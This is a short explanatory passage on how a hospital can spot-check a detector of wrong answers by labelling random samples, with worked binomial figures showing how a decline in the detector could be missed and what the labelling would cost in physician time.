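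Some changes will go unnoticed, so the hospital also needs to label a random sample of new answers regularly, including ones that the detector passed. Even this check can easily miss a deterioration. Suppose the sample contains 50 wrong answers. If the detector still lets through 10% of wrong answers, about five will have passed, and the chance of ten or more is about 2.5%, so the hospital could treat ten as a sign that the detector has got worse. But if the detector now lets through 20%, there is still a 44% chance that fewer than ten will have passed and the hospital will miss the change. At an error rate of 5%, finding 50 wrong answers would require labeling about 1,000 answers, which would take about 83 hours of physician time.
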